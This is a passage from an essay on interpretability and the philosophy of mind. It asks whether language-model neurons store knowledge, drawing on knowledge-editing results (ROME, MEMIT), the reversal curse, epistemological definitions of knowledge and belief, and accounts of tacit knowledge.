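Switching off the determiner neurons changed BERT's probabilities a lot but rarely its choice of determiner. On the main BLiMP set, BERT preferred the right determiner in 100% of pairs before the edit and 94.8% after it, the largest drop in the four sets tested. The edit raised the odds of "this" against "these" by a factor of about nine (4.16 × 2.24, from the probabilities above), so it would reverse a choice only where BERT had favoured "these" by less than nine to one.

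For facts, Niu and colleagues cite *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023). In its results, Dai and colleagues' editing method produced the intended new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the dataset and on whether the model was GPT-J or T5-XL. Niu and colleagues argue that if a change in probability indicates how much knowledge the neurons store, effects this small cannot support the claim that the neurons store that knowledge.

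ROME is much better at producing the new answer, so it was used to test whether an edit carries over to statements that should change with it. The symmetry test, run on 703 facts, changed the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome, for example, and checked whether the model then gave "Canada" a higher probability than "Italy" after "Rome is the capital of". A reverse version, run on 234 facts, edited "Ottawa is the capital of" and then asked for the capital. The synonym test, run on 568 facts, changed the philosopher Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics, for example, and checked whether the model was then more likely to call him a linguist than a philosopher.

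| Model | Edited relation | Edit succeeded | Edit carried over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | Field of work | 99.82% | 52.35% (synonym) |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital of | 96.37% | 23.71% (symmetry) |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital | 99.79% | 25.17% (symmetry) |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Field of work | 100% | 58.36% (synonym) |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Capital of | 100% | 33.40% (symmetry) |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Capital | 100% | 33.64% (symmetry) |

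Niu and colleagues give no scores for the unedited models, so it is hard to tell how much the edits improved on them. But in one striking example, after an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer", GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache while still recommending a dentist for tooth pain.

Yao and colleagues had earlier introduced a broader test of this kind, which they called portability. It has three parts: replacing the subject with another name for it, asking the question in reverse, and asking something that requires one further fact. If an edit moves the computer scientist Watts Humphrey's studies from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model should say that he lived in Ann Arbor as a student and not in Dublin. They used only questions for which the model already knew the linking fact, here the location of the university. On GPT-J, the results for three methods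 were:

| Method | Other name | Reversed question | One further fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 37.42% | 46.42% | 50.91% |
| MEMIT | 27.73% | 47.67% | 52.74% |
| IKE | 88.77% | 92.96% | 55.38% |

MEMIT extends ROME to many facts and several layers at once. IKE leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact into the prompt with some examples, so its results are a rough guide to what GPT-J can do with a fact in its prompt. Compared with IKE, ROME does badly on questions that use other names or reverse the fact. ROME is almost as good as IKE on questions that need one further fact, so most of its failures on those questions probably reflect GPT-J's limited reasoning.

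### The argument for token expression patterns

Niu and colleagues' case can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The method that finds knowledge neurons for facts also finds neurons for grammar, with similar results.
2. What these neurons do follows how often words occur together, and not grammatical or factual categories.
3. Edits to MLP layers do not carry over to other statements as changes in knowledge would.
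4. Therefore, MLP neurons store token expression patterns and not knowledge.

The first premise is roughly true of BERT, but a defender of knowledge neurons can accept it. Knowing English grammar is also a kind of knowledge, so a method that finds neurons for both facts and grammar might be finding two kinds of knowledge. A less favorable explanation is that the method picks out neurons that affect many predictions of every sort. The published lists for the smallest version of GPT-2 support this explanation. The search linked five neurons to masculine reflexives ("himself"), and three of them, numbers 1611, 2044 and 2910 in the last layer, belong to the group that Balogh calls routing neurons. Each of these three also ranked highly for most of Balogh's factual prompts. A neuron that scores highly both for "himself" and for the capital of France is a poor candidate for storing knowledge of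 either, or a token pattern specific to either.

The evidence for the second premise comes almost entirely from determiners in BERT, and it is ambiguous, as the example of "scattered" shows. Niu and colleagues did not run a comparable test on facts. One such test would check whether suppressing the neurons for Ireland's capital also makes "Guinness" less likely in sentences about Ireland. If it did, the neurons would seem to hold a loose association with the country instead of the fact about its capital.

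The argument relies mostly on the third premise, which concerns ROME. ROME changes a whole layer, so the premise is not direct evidence about the small sets of neurons that the search returns. The premise also depends on the assumption that if a model had knowledge in its MLP layers, editing those layers would change everything that depends on the knowledge. That assumption could be wrong because the editing method is crude, or because models don't store knowledge in a form that works in both directions.

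### Whether the editing tool is to blame

A poor edit may show little about what the weights contained beforehand, just as a surgeon's failure to restore a patient's memory does not show that the brain holds no memories. This objection applies especially to the low success rates on facts, which come from one early method. *Precise Localization of Memories* later reported that editing selected neurons in GPT-J, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 worked significantly better than methods based on causal tracing, especially at leaving other facts unchanged.

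*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) examines what edits made with ROME and MEMIT do inside GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers trained a "mask", a fixed set of weights to zero out in the edited layer, to undo 3,000 edits, then tested it on 1,700 edits not used in training. For ROME in GPT-2 XL, a mask that removed 10% of the layer's weights made the model prefer the original answer again in 82% of the new cases. Across both methods and all three models, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%.

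ROME adds a correction to the existing weights without deleting them, so the old answer's return is not very surprising. More surprisingly, a single mask undoes edits to unrelated facts, which suggests that the edits share a mechanism. Holmov and colleagues propose that the edited layer boosts the new answer far more strongly than usual (in GPT-2 XL, its contribution was 35 times the normal one), later attention layers respond disproportionately, and the new answer outweighs the original fact without erasing it. When they applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

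Their measurements also show that edited facts are very unlike those the model learned through ordinary training. In GPT-2 XL, the original answers had an average probability of 4.5% before editing, while the edited answers had 87% afterwards. A single ROME edit raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 17.8 to 44.5 on average. Niu and colleagues used the same method on the same model, so they may have been observing a damaged network. That would explain their symmetry and synonym results without implying anything about how the model stores unedited facts.

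Other methods produce edits that carry over better. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that models edited with ROME, MEMIT or a successor, AlphaEdit, often give the edited answer but struggle with questions that require reasoning from it. Training the model on such questions made it much better at using the new facts. Training it the same way on direct questions gave similar accuracy on the facts themselves but much worse reasoning. *EtCon* (2025) adds a second training stage after the edit to help the model use the new fact in its reasoning. It scored 24.2% on questions that combine two facts and 33.3% on those that combine four, compared with 2.7% and 4.2% for a simpler method. Those scores are still low, but they show that how well an edit carries over depends heavily on the editing method.

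In one of their grammatical examples, Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are", and found that the edit did not affect sentences about pilots. They take this as a sign that ROME changes an association between particular words. But ROME is designed not to affect other subjects, so this result cannot show whether the model has a general rule for verbs.

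So the third premise is true of ROME but only weakly supports the conclusion. But that does not mean particular neurons hold knowledge, because even a fully consistent edit would not show where the model had stored the old fact.

### Should knowledge work in reverse?

The symmetry test has a flaw of its own. Suppose a person learns that Canada's capital is now Rome and hears nothing about Italy. The natural answer to "Rome is the capital of ___" is still "Italy", or perhaps "Italy and Canada". Niu and colleagues count this as a failure on the grounds that each country has one capital and each capital belongs to one country, but the edit alone doesn't stop Rome from being Italy's capital. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the related point that swapping the two ends of a statement doesn't always produce a statement that follows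 from the original.

It would be fairer to test the model on Ottawa. In Niu and colleagues' example, the edited GPT-2 XL named Rome as Canada's capital but completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada's federalist system of government". These answers do conflict. An invented city would also work, because the model would not already associate it with another country.

Even a fair test may require more than ordinary training achieves. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on made-up facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Given the name, which came first in training, the largest model supplied the description 50.0% of the time. Given the description, it supplied the name 0.0% of the time, and it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. For facts that put the description first, the model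 scored 96.7% in the original direction and 0.1% in reverse. Training on paraphrases, larger datasets and other facts stated in both orders did not help.

GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name from the resulting 1,573 pairs, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This comparison is less controlled, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training text. Yet GPT-4 easily reversed such statements when they appeared in its prompt, so it was capable of the relevant logic.

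If models cannot reverse facts they learned from text, it seems unreasonable to reject an edit because the model cannot reverse the edited fact. But Niu and colleagues could reply that the reversal failure strengthens their case, because it shows that ordinary training also produces one-way associations between words. The objection weakens symmetry as a test of editing but does not settle whether a one-way association can be knowledge. People can often translate a foreign word into their own language but not the other way round, and few would say that they don't know what the word means.

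BERT complicates the reply, because it can learn to answer reversed questions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared next-token training with BERT's training, which involves predicting hidden words. On reversed questions about made-up celebrities, a large version of BERT scored 86.4%, while a model with next-token training scored near zero. But BERT's accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0% when training never hid the entity that the question asked for.

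They then found that the MLP activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and that a linear probe could not reliably distinguish the step between them from the step to certain other facts. This suggests that the model stores a fact and its reverse separately, although the evidence comes from a small sample of facts and doesn't exclude a more complex link between the two. If they are stored separately, changing one would leave the other in place, which is what Niu and colleagues observed after their edits.

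A network may still hold knowledge of a fact that it stores in two separate patterns, but no single pattern then supports every statement of that fact. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to find one small set of neurons for each fact, regardless of how good ROME is.

It is less clear whether the one-way pattern is permanent. According to *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), a model trained to reason step by step does somewhat better on reversed questions. It can work around the problem by recalling facts in the forward direction, from candidate names to their descriptions, until a description matches the question. It was still less accurate than models given the fact in the prompt. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead changed the training data, which raised a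 one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 50%. They also proved that even a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts with their method, so the failure is not built into the architecture.

### Larger units and differences of degree

Niu and colleagues' conclusion is about MLP neurons, and they recommend studying whole circuits, which include attention. Knowledge that no single neuron holds might be spread over such a circuit. Later work also suggests that knowledge of a fact can be spread out. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, describe distinct sets of neurons that store the same fact. *Knowledge Localization* proposes associating neurons with particular queries, because different questions about one fact can depend on different neurons. This would help explain why edits survive rewording better than reversal. It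 also supports Niu and colleagues' conclusion about individual neurons, since a neuron that matters for only one way of asking stores something closer to a pattern of expression than to the fact.

A circuit, like a single neuron, could store only patterns of word use. To establish that a circuit holds knowledge, researchers would have to show that it handles synonyms, reversals and consequences, tests that single neurons have not passed.

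A deeper objection is that "pattern" and "knowledge" may differ only in degree. ROME's edits carry over to most rephrased prompts, to synonyms about half the time, and to reversed statements in a quarter to a third of cases. These results give no threshold at which a pattern would become knowledge. There are also intermediate positions. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), for example, looks for a kind of knowledge between explicitly representing a rule and merely conforming to it. A difference of degree can still be a real difference, as between a hill and a mountain, but then Niu and colleagues need to explain how far a pattern must extend before it counts as knowledge. They require symmetry and synonymy without arguing that these are the right requirements, or that a component must meet them every time.

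The term "token expression pattern" also needs limits. Everything a language model produces is a sequence of tokens, so a complicated enough pattern could describe any behaviour, including an edit that carried over perfectly. The term must predict particular failures to be a viable alternative to "knowledge" as an explanation. If neurons store patterns of expression, their effect should vary with how common a wording is, even when the fact stays the same. For example, a neuron that helps with "toothache" should help less with "odontalgia", even in a model that can correctly explain that the words are synonyms.

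## What epistemology requires of knowledge and belief

How far a pattern must extend before it counts as knowledge depends on what knowledge is. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies this question, offers several answers, nearly all developed with people in mind. Under most of them, knowing something requires believing it and being right about it, but they differ on what else is required.

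### Five definitions of knowledge

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five definitions from philosophy to language models:

- Knowledge is true belief, as Crispin Sartwell argues. Anyone who believes that Dublin is the capital of Ireland knows it, whatever led them to believe it. (A guess doesn't count, because people don't really believe their guesses.)
- Knowledge is true belief with something to back it up. The traditional requirement is a justification, which a traveller has after looking up the capital in an atlas but not after reading it in a horoscope. Robert Nozick required instead that the belief track the truth, so that the traveller would not hold it if it were false.
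- Knowledge is a basic state of mind, which philosophers cannot analyse into belief plus other ingredients. This is Timothy Williamson's view. Someone who sees that it is raining simply knows that it is.
- Knowledge is true belief that comes from intellectual virtues such as care and open-mindedness, a view that Linda Zagzebski developed. A detective who names the culprit after weighing the evidence knows who did it, but one who names the same person out of prejudice does not.
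- Knowledge is belief that leads to accurate predictions, an idea that Fierro and colleagues draw from J. L. Austin. A sailor who believes that the tide turns at noon knows it if plans based on that belief work out.

Whether a belief that is true by luck counts as knowledge depends on the definition. Suppose a researcher edits a model so that it names the wrong city as a country's capital, and the country later happens to move its capital to that city. The model's answer is now true. If its other answers fit with this one, the model knows the capital under Sartwell's definition and the predictive one. It does not know it under Nozick's, because it would have given the same answer if the capital had not moved.

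Fierro and colleagues also surveyed about 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists on which definitions of knowledge they prefer and whether language models can know things. A survey can show how experts use the word, which helps writers avoid misleading them, but majority support would not make a definition correct. Views about whole models also don't necessarily apply to individual neurons.

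### Which conditions a neuron could meet

Truth applies to statements, and a neuron's activation is only a number. A researcher can pair the two, for example by reading a high activation of BERT's plural neuron as the statement "the noun here is plural", which is true of some sentences and false of others. Whether a factual statement is true also depends on the world. When BERT came out in 2018, the capital of Kazakhstan was called Astana. The government renamed it Nur-Sultan in March 2019 and changed the name back in September 2022. If some of BERT's neurons make it answer "Astana", that answer was true, then false for three and a half years, then true again, while the weights stayed the same. So nobody can tell from the neurons alone whether they hold a truth.

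Belief is harder to attribute to a neuron, because beliefs combine to support further beliefs. A person who believes that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, and that parliaments usually sit in capitals, will expect to find the Irish parliament in Dublin. Fierro and colleagues' version of the true-belief definition requires a model to believe what follows from a statement as well as the statement itself. A single neuron can only add more or less of one fixed vector, so other components have to do any inferring. A large circuit might meet the condition, but the belief would then belong to the whole circuit rather than to a neuron in it.

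If justification means having reasons, the concept doesn't apply to a neuron, which cannot weigh evidence or withdraw an answer when challenged. A whole model can at least state reasons, though these may not be what produced its answer. Some philosophers count a belief as justified if it comes from a good source, even if the believer can't name the source. That suits a model that learned from encyclopedias, but it makes justification depend on how the model got its weights. Two neurons could have identical weights, one because of encyclopedia articles and the other because of a joke edit, and only the first would meet this standard.

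Reliability is the condition a neuron could most plausibly meet. The plural neuron would be reliable if, over a wide range of sentences, it were active before plural nouns and inactive before singular ones. Researchers can measure this directly, and they can use activation patching to check whether the neuron's activity affects the model's output. But a good thermometer is reliable too, and few people would say it knows the temperature. Reliability alone therefore supports a label such as "plural detector" better than one that mentions knowledge.

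The other definitions give even less support to knowledge neurons. Zagzebski's condition doesn't apply to a neuron, which can't be careful or open-minded. Predictive success is too broad a criterion, because training shapes nearly every neuron to help predict words. Williamson's view might suggest looking for components that store knowledge separately from the model's other representations, but Fierro and colleagues point out that no one has identified any.

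Whole models are better candidates for knowledge than their components, since researchers can question them. Fierro and colleagues propose evaluation protocols based on the definitions of knowledge they consider most relevant. A test of true belief must include rewordings of the question and other statements that follow from the answer or conflict with it. A test of justified belief must also examine the basis for the answer, and a test of predictive knowledge must give the model tasks in which the fact matters. A benchmark that asks each question once therefore provides little evidence of knowledge under any of these definitions.

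A model could pass all these tests even if none of its components did. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a "localisation fallacy" in which researchers overlook this possibility. They find a circuit that performs a task soundly in some cases, notice that the model doesn't use it in others, and conclude that the model lacks understanding in those cases. The conclusion follows only if no other part of the model could perform the task soundly.

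### Four standards for belief

Nearly every definition of knowledge includes belief, so whether a model's components can hold knowledge depends largely on whether anything inside the model counts as a belief. Researchers have mostly searched for beliefs by training probes to separate true sentences from false ones. According to Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), such a search would have to find an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or as likely to some degree, and that the model uses when generating text.

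Some critics say that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its method. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, not for being right, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict the next word.

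They look inside the model partly because the usual ways of measuring human belief don't work on it. One such method pays people for accurate forecasts. Someone who announces a probability x for a statement receives

1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true, and 1 − x² dollars if it is false.

Suppose a bet pays one dollar minus the squared error of the probability a person states. Someone who is 70% sure does best on average by saying 0.7, which earns an expected 1 − 0.7 × 0.09 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.79 dollars, while claiming certainty earns an expected 0.70. A language model cannot receive the money, and there is no clear reason to think it would care. But researchers can read and alter a model's internal states far more easily than a person's.

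Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for a belief-like representation. One of these, accuracy, requires that a probe reading the representation correctly classifies most statements the model should have true beliefs about. Researchers can test this with settled facts, but many other properties coincide with truth on those facts, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, they re-examined probes that had classified common facts with more than 80% accuracy. The original data included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when the training data included some negated sentences. The probes had apparently detected a property that coincided with truth only in affirmative sentences.

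The coherence standard requires the verdicts to fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and a high probability for one statement should mean a low one for its negation. The method must also work on combinations, such as two statements joined by "and". Researchers can apply this test without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to one. But coherence alone is too weak. A probe that tracked "most Westerners believe this" instead of truth might also give fairly coherent verdicts, and a probing method that relied mainly on coherence failed on rephrased sentences with negations.

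Uniformity means that the same way of reading the representation works for different subjects. A researcher could test for it by training a probe on sentences about cities and trying it on sentences about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false can differ even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model might track truth differently for each subject, but researchers could not then read its beliefs about new subjects. What counts as uniform may change as methods improve. If researchers had a theory of which layer handles which kind of sentence, one method could cover many layers.

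Finally, the model must use the representation as a belief. A researcher can test this by pushing the internal state for a sentence towards "false" and checking whether the model's performance suffers as expected. In a hypothetical case from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model chooses an umbrella over a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If changing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from "true" to "false" makes it choose the newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation.

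Whether a model uses a belief is harder to test than whether it uses grammatical information, where changing its representation of "people" from plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are". A belief has no single expected effect, because what a system does also depends on its aims. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs, but they would write different things. Marks and Tegmark therefore used a simple task in which the model had to say whether a statement was true, and they changed the activations that supposedly encoded truth. Williams and colleagues recount that Marks and Tegmark ran these interventions and built new datasets partly in response to Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier criticism.

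All four standards come in degrees. The better a representation meets them, the more helpful it is to regard it as a belief, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't set a minimum score. They point out that human beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. They also accept that models may have nothing that meets the standards, in which case it would not be very useful to talk about their beliefs. The lack of a threshold fits the mixed results of model editing, but it also means that two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to call a representation a belief.

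The standards overlap with Harding's conditions for representation but add coherence and uniformity, which both count against the idea that each belief has its own neuron. A neuron that responds only to questions about Ireland's capital can't be uniform across subjects, because it doesn't separate true from false on any other subject. A direction that separates true from false in general could be uniform, but it wouldn't contain any particular fact. If such a direction exists, the belief that Dublin is Ireland's capital is a relation between that direction and the model's internal state when it processes that sentence, so no single neuron could hold the belief by itself.

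### Parts and wholes

Even a component that met all these standards might be the wrong kind of thing to have beliefs. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argue in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003) that perceiving, thinking and knowing are attributes of a whole animal, and that it makes no sense to ascribe them to its brain or parts of its brain. They call this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. They deny that such talk is just a manner of speaking, because neuroscientists use it in their explanations. If a scientist explains how a person knows something by saying that part of the brain knows it, the explanation depends on the word "knows".

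Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, accept that some descriptions apply to a part as well as a whole. A leg can hurt, for example. But they compare knowledge to flying, which an aeroplane does and its engines do not, although flight is entirely mechanical. In their view, knowledge is a complex set of abilities. An animal that knows where the water is can go there, return to it and lead others to it, and its behaviour is the evidence that it knows. The brain makes these abilities possible but does not itself have them.

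They also reject the idea that a brain encodes knowledge. They say a code needs conventions that its senders and intended readers have agreed on, and nobody agreed on any for neurons. A scientist can infer a dry summer from a narrow tree ring, but that doesn't mean the tree contains a coded record of the weather. Similarly, a successful probe shows that a researcher can derive a property from a component's activations.

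Bennett and Hacker think that ascribing knowledge to a computer is a mistake, but not a confusion of part and whole, because computers don't know anything either. They do allow that people can store information in a computer, as in a filing cabinet. It is unclear whether BERT's weights are more like files in a cabinet or like tree rings, which scientists have to interpret. Engineers chose the format of the weights, but nobody put the capital of Ireland in a particular row, and researchers have to work out what the weights do.

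This argument proves less about language models than it seems to. If a whole model knows nothing, the term "knowledge neuron" is wrong for that reason, and the distinction between part and whole adds little. If a whole model does know things, the comparison with flying suggests that its neurons don't, but it doesn't rule out knowledge in units between the neuron and the whole model. A model interacts almost entirely by receiving and producing text, so a circuit that could answer varied questions about Ireland would have more of the relevant abilities than a piece of brain tissue, which can't do anything like answering on its own.

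The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the neuroscientists in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007), which is quoted at length in Better Movement's *Does The Brain Think?* Dennett agrees that ascribing full belief to part of a brain would be a fallacy, but says scientists ascribe only reduced kinds of belief, "stripped of many of their everyday connotations", such as responsibility and comprehension. He compares this to a young child's belief that her father is a doctor. She has only a rough idea of what a doctor is, but it seems natural to say that she believes it in a way.

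Dennett thinks this way of talking helps scientists explain a mind. They divide a person into subsystems that each have some of the person's abilities, divide those into simpler ones, and continue until the parts are so simple that a machine could replace them. Each step describes the parts in less mental terms, so the explanation doesn't go on forever. He accepts that theorists sometimes take their own descriptions too literally, and cites psychologists who study mental imagery as an example.

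Bennett and Hacker answer that the child can say that her father is a doctor, and point to his office when someone asks where the doctor is. Part of a brain can't do anything like this, so it doesn't meet even a weakened standard for belief. They compare saying that it "sort of believes" something to calling the brain a sort of ocean because it has waves. They also ask whether part of a brain that "sort of believes" a door is open has a reason to act, or only a sort of reason.

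Scientists can sometimes answer that last question. In a language model, a reduced sense of "believes" could mean that a component carries information about whether a sentence is true, and that changing the component changes the output accordingly. Researchers can test both claims. In his foreword to Bennett and Hacker's book, the physiologist Denis Noble proposes a similar check, which is to state the opposite of the new claim and ask whether any conceivable experiment could decide between the two. "This direction tracks truth" passes because a test on negated sentences could show that it doesn't. "These neurons hold knowledge" passes only after someone specifies what the neurons would do differently if they held something less than knowledge.

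Bennett and Hacker appeal to the rules for using psychological words, but many competent scientists use those words differently, which is another difficulty for their view. The book chapter *The Nonsense View* argues that their criticism fails by its own standards, and adds that neuroscientists who know of the criticism don't accept it. The chapter contrasts both sides with Literalism, the view that psychological words can apply literally to brains and their parts, with no need for Dennett's reduced sense.

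Dennett's defence doesn't help the phrase "knowledge neuron" much, because his method relies on each part having less ability than the whole. A neuron that knows the capital of Ireland would have the same ability that researchers wanted to explain, so the ability would remain unexplained. By Dennett's standard, labels are more useful when they describe simpler tasks, as "a neuron that detects mentions of Ireland" does. A researcher can combine that task with other simple ones to explain how the model arrives at "Dublin".

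### A new concept of knowledge

If the ordinary concept of knowledge doesn't fit language models, philosophers could engineer one that does, as L. A. Paul has proposed. Queloz and Beckmann, in *Re-Engineering the Concept of Understanding for AI*, make a similar proposal for the concept of understanding. They argue that the new concept should draw on both what researchers have found inside models and what the existing concept is for.

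Philosophers call this kind of work conceptual engineering, and critics often complain that it changes the subject. P. F. Strawson objected in the 1960s to Rudolf Carnap's project of replacing everyday concepts with more precise ones. A new concept of knowledge leaves the original question unanswered, just as redefining a cognitive label as a technical term does. Bennett and Hacker make a similar point about brains. They allow that scientists could introduce a secondary use of "conscious" for a brain whose owner is awake, but they see no benefit in it.

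But a concept can change without harmfully changing the subject. "Memory" now has an established sense for computers, and hardly anyone infers that a memory chip consciously recalls its past. The new sense is useful because it keeps some of what the old one implied (information is stored and can be retrieved later) and people know which implications it has dropped. Whether a new concept of knowledge could work as well depends on which implications it keeps.

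One way to choose the conditions for knowledge is to ask what people use the concept for. The philosopher Edward Craig argued that it helps them identify reliable informants. A concept designed for that purpose could apply to a whole model if its answers were reliable and stayed consistent when questions were reworded, and perhaps if it could indicate when it was unsure. The concept might not require consciousness or human-like reasons. Someone who denies that models know anything in the ordinary sense could still accept that this concept captures something people care about when they ask a model a question.

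The same concept wouldn't apply to neurons, because nobody can ask a neuron anything. Researchers want labels for components so that they can predict what will happen when they change one, and that purpose would need a different concept. They might say that a component "holds" a fact if changing the component changes the model's answers to every question that depends on the fact, and to no others. That definition would be clear and testable, and Niu and colleagues' tests of symmetry and synonymy could help check whether a component meets it. But the critics claimed that such components lack knowledge in the ordinary sense, and a definition that leaves out belief and justification doesn't contradict that claim.

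## Tacit knowledge as a middle position

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that everyone who speaks English knows the rules of its grammar, although few speakers could state those rules and many would not understand them if a linguist did. Philosophers call this kind of knowledge, held without conscious belief, tacit knowledge. If people can have it, perhaps a neural network or one of its components can too. But anyone who attributes unstated rules to a speaker has to explain how to tell which rules the speaker knows.

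### Quine's challenge

The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, illustrated the problem with two imaginary schools in Denmark. The boys in one learn English from an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin, and the boys in the other from a more modern one. The two grammars count the same sentences as correct, so all the boys end up speaking alike. Both sets of rules fit every boy's speech, but each set guides only the boys who learned it. A rule fits behavior that it truly describes and guides behavior that it helps cause. The law of gravity fits the motion of a falling stone, but it doesn't guide the stone the way a recipe guides a cook.

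Native speakers of English fit both grammars, but neither grammar guides them, apart from a few remnants of school lessons. Chomsky needed a middle condition, in which rules guide people who can't state them. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could favour one set of rules over another that allows the same sentences. Suppose one grammar divides the string ABC into AB and C, while another divides it into A and BC. Speakers' judgements about which strings are correct can't decide between the grammars, because both predict the same judgements. Asking speakers which division is real doesn't help either, since linguists don't yet know what would make one of them real. Quine thought the evidence would have to come from speakers' other dispositions, such as which transformations of a sentence they accept.

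The same problem arises for networks. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Céline Budding imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers might fit a rule about ears (pointy for cats, floppy for dogs) and also a rule about pupils (slitted for cats, round for dogs). A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils could show which rule fits the answers better, but it would not show what inside the network produces them. And if two rules agree on every possible picture, no picture can distinguish them. But researchers have an advantage over Quine's linguists because they can examine the inside of the network and change it.

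### Evans's language of a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans gave an influential answer to Quine in his 1981 essay *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*. He described a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, in which every sentence consists of one name and one predicate, such as "Ann sings". The language therefore has 100 sentences. One theory of this language gives the meaning of each sentence separately. Another gives the meaning of each name and predicate, and works out the meanings of sentences by combining them. Both theories assign the same meanings to all 100 sentences, so both fit anyone who speaks the language.

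Suppose that a list learner has memorized what each sentence means, and that a word learner has learned the words. The list learner has a hundred separate dispositions, one for each sentence. The word learner has twenty, one for each word, and uses two of them for every sentence. Evans held that attributing a disposition to a speaker means claiming that some state of the speaker causally explains all the behaviour the disposition covers, not just that the behaviour is regular. The word learner therefore has a single state that helps to explain the response to all ten sentences about Ann, such as "Ann sings" and "Ann runs", and the list learner has no such state.

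As long as the language stays the same, both speakers understand the same sentences. The difference appears when something changes. If both of them find out what "Zoe sings" means, and "Zoe" is a new name, the list learner gains one sentence. The word learner can work out whom the name refers to and so gains ten. If an illness destroys the word learner's state for "Ann", ten sentences go at once and the other ninety remain. The list learner would need ten separate failures to end up in the same condition. If the failures struck at random, the chance that all ten lost sentences would share a name is

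10 / C(100, 10) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹³,

where C(100, 10), about 17 trillion, is the number of ways to choose ten sentences from a hundred.

Damage is rarely random, however. If the list learner's brain stored the sentences in alphabetical order, the ones about Ann would be side by side and a single injury could remove them all. But the ten sentences with "sings" would be scattered through the list, and no local injury would remove exactly those. A speaker who sometimes lost every sentence with a particular name and sometimes every sentence with a particular predicate would be much harder to explain without a state for each word.

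Evans's example answers only part of Quine's challenge. Quine already accepted that speakers don't learn every sentence separately, and thought the point too uncontroversial to count as a claim. His puzzle concerned two grammars that both build sentences from parts. Evans's method should extend to that case, since someone who handles AB as a unit might lose it as a unit, but his hundred-sentence example doesn't show this.

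Wright (1986) resisted explaining tacit knowledge through dispositions at all. He complained that Evans's account makes it hard to see how philosophers could begin a theory of meaning a priori, without doing experiments. He also thought the account needlessly stops such a theory from answering the questions that made it interesting. Language model researchers have less reason to worry about the first complaint, because they expect to do experiments anyway.

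### Davies's three constraints

In 1990 Martin Davies developed this approach into a set of conditions for attributing tacit knowledge to neural networks. He placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if the rule is written into it, as in a program that consults a database of facts. It merely conforms to a rule if its outputs match what the rule describes. It has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule corresponds to a structure that causes the system's behaviour but is not written out anywhere.

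Budding explains Davies's conditions with a toy network that completes prompts about tourist attractions, such as "The Brandenburg Gate is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". It has only two possible outputs, "Paris" and "Berlin", and it always gives the right one. It has tacit knowledge if it meets three constraints:

- **Semantic description:** the network's input and output states represent something, so that an observer can describe them by what they mean.
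- **Causal systematicity:** when several input–output pairs share a pattern of meaning, one internal mechanism mediates all of them. In Davies's words, there is "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor".
- **Syntactic structure:** inputs of the same semantic type share a property that allows the network to recognize them and that determines how it processes them.

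"Syntactic" here refers to a physical property of an input that determines what the input causes, much as a key's shape determines which lock it opens, and not to grammar. In the toy network, this could be a unit that is active for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower and no others. Syntactic structure connects the other two constraints because it ensures that inputs with the same meaning reach the same mechanism.

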